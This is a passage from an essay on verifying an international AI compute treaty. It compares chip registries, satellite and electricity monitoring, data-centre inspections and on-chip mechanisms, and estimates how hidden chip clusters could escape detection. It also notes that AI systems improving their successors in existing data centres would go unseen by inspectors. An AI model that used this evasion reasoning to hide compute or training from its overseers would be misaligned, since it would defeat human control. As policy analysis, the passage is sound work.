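Dodge and Hochberg think verification is impossible. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and plan a cyberattack, and that an inspector would see no change between the two. They are right that inspectors cannot see what a model's users intend. But their own policy of denying China chips requires the United States to know where chips go. Continuations argues that advanced chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they pass through only a few chokepoints. It suggests a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency whose inspectors could visit data centres at short notice.

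| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip | Practical for new chips, because few factories make them | Smuggling, older stock, and undeclared chips made in China |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are and roughly how much computing they hold | Usable now | Small or disguised sites |
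| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Technically simple, but needs both governments' permission | Sites that nobody declared |
| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is, or what kind of work it is doing | Location checks exist, while reliable records of a chip's work are still experimental | Tampering by the owner |

Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at a site that a government had declared, rather than every chip. If 1 percent of the chips had been used to break the rules, and inspectors had a reliable test of what a chip had been doing, a random check of 300 would find at least one violation 95 percent of the time. The test is the difficult part. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the work and see whether it matched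 what the owner had declared. Companies would worry that inspectors could learn too much from those snapshots, which is a long-standing problem with inspections.

These methods cannot find a chip that is missing from the list. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40 percent of that in training. Sixteen of them, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring, would need about five years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is cautious. A thousand hidden chips would reach the limit in 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could hide. A hundred thousand would draw about 140 megawatts and need their own substation. Electricity use can therefore reveal a project at the frontier, but not a small one that breaks a strict limit.

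More efficient training makes small projects more dangerous each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in a language model had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a thousand hidden chips could do after two years what 8,000 could do at the start. A limit on computing would have to fall by the same factor to keep its original effect, which is why the draft treaty also bans research. But a ban on research is even harder to check, because the evidence may be a few people and a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, spies and defectors. In the case of the Soviet germ weapons programme, the decisive defector arrived 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons.

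On-chip mechanisms could help, since a chip that could not be used in a large unlicensed training run would enforce a limit wherever it was. But China would hardly accept a device in its data centres that an American company could use to switch them off, and the United States would have equal reason to distrust a Chinese one. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design and test such a mechanism together.

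With current tools, the two governments could most easily verify a cap on the size or number of the largest data centres, much as navies once counted battleships. A cap would limit the biggest training runs without giving foreign inspectors access to a company's models. It would do little about Amodei's main fear, because a company could use its existing data centres to run AI systems that improve their successors, and overhead images would not reveal this use.
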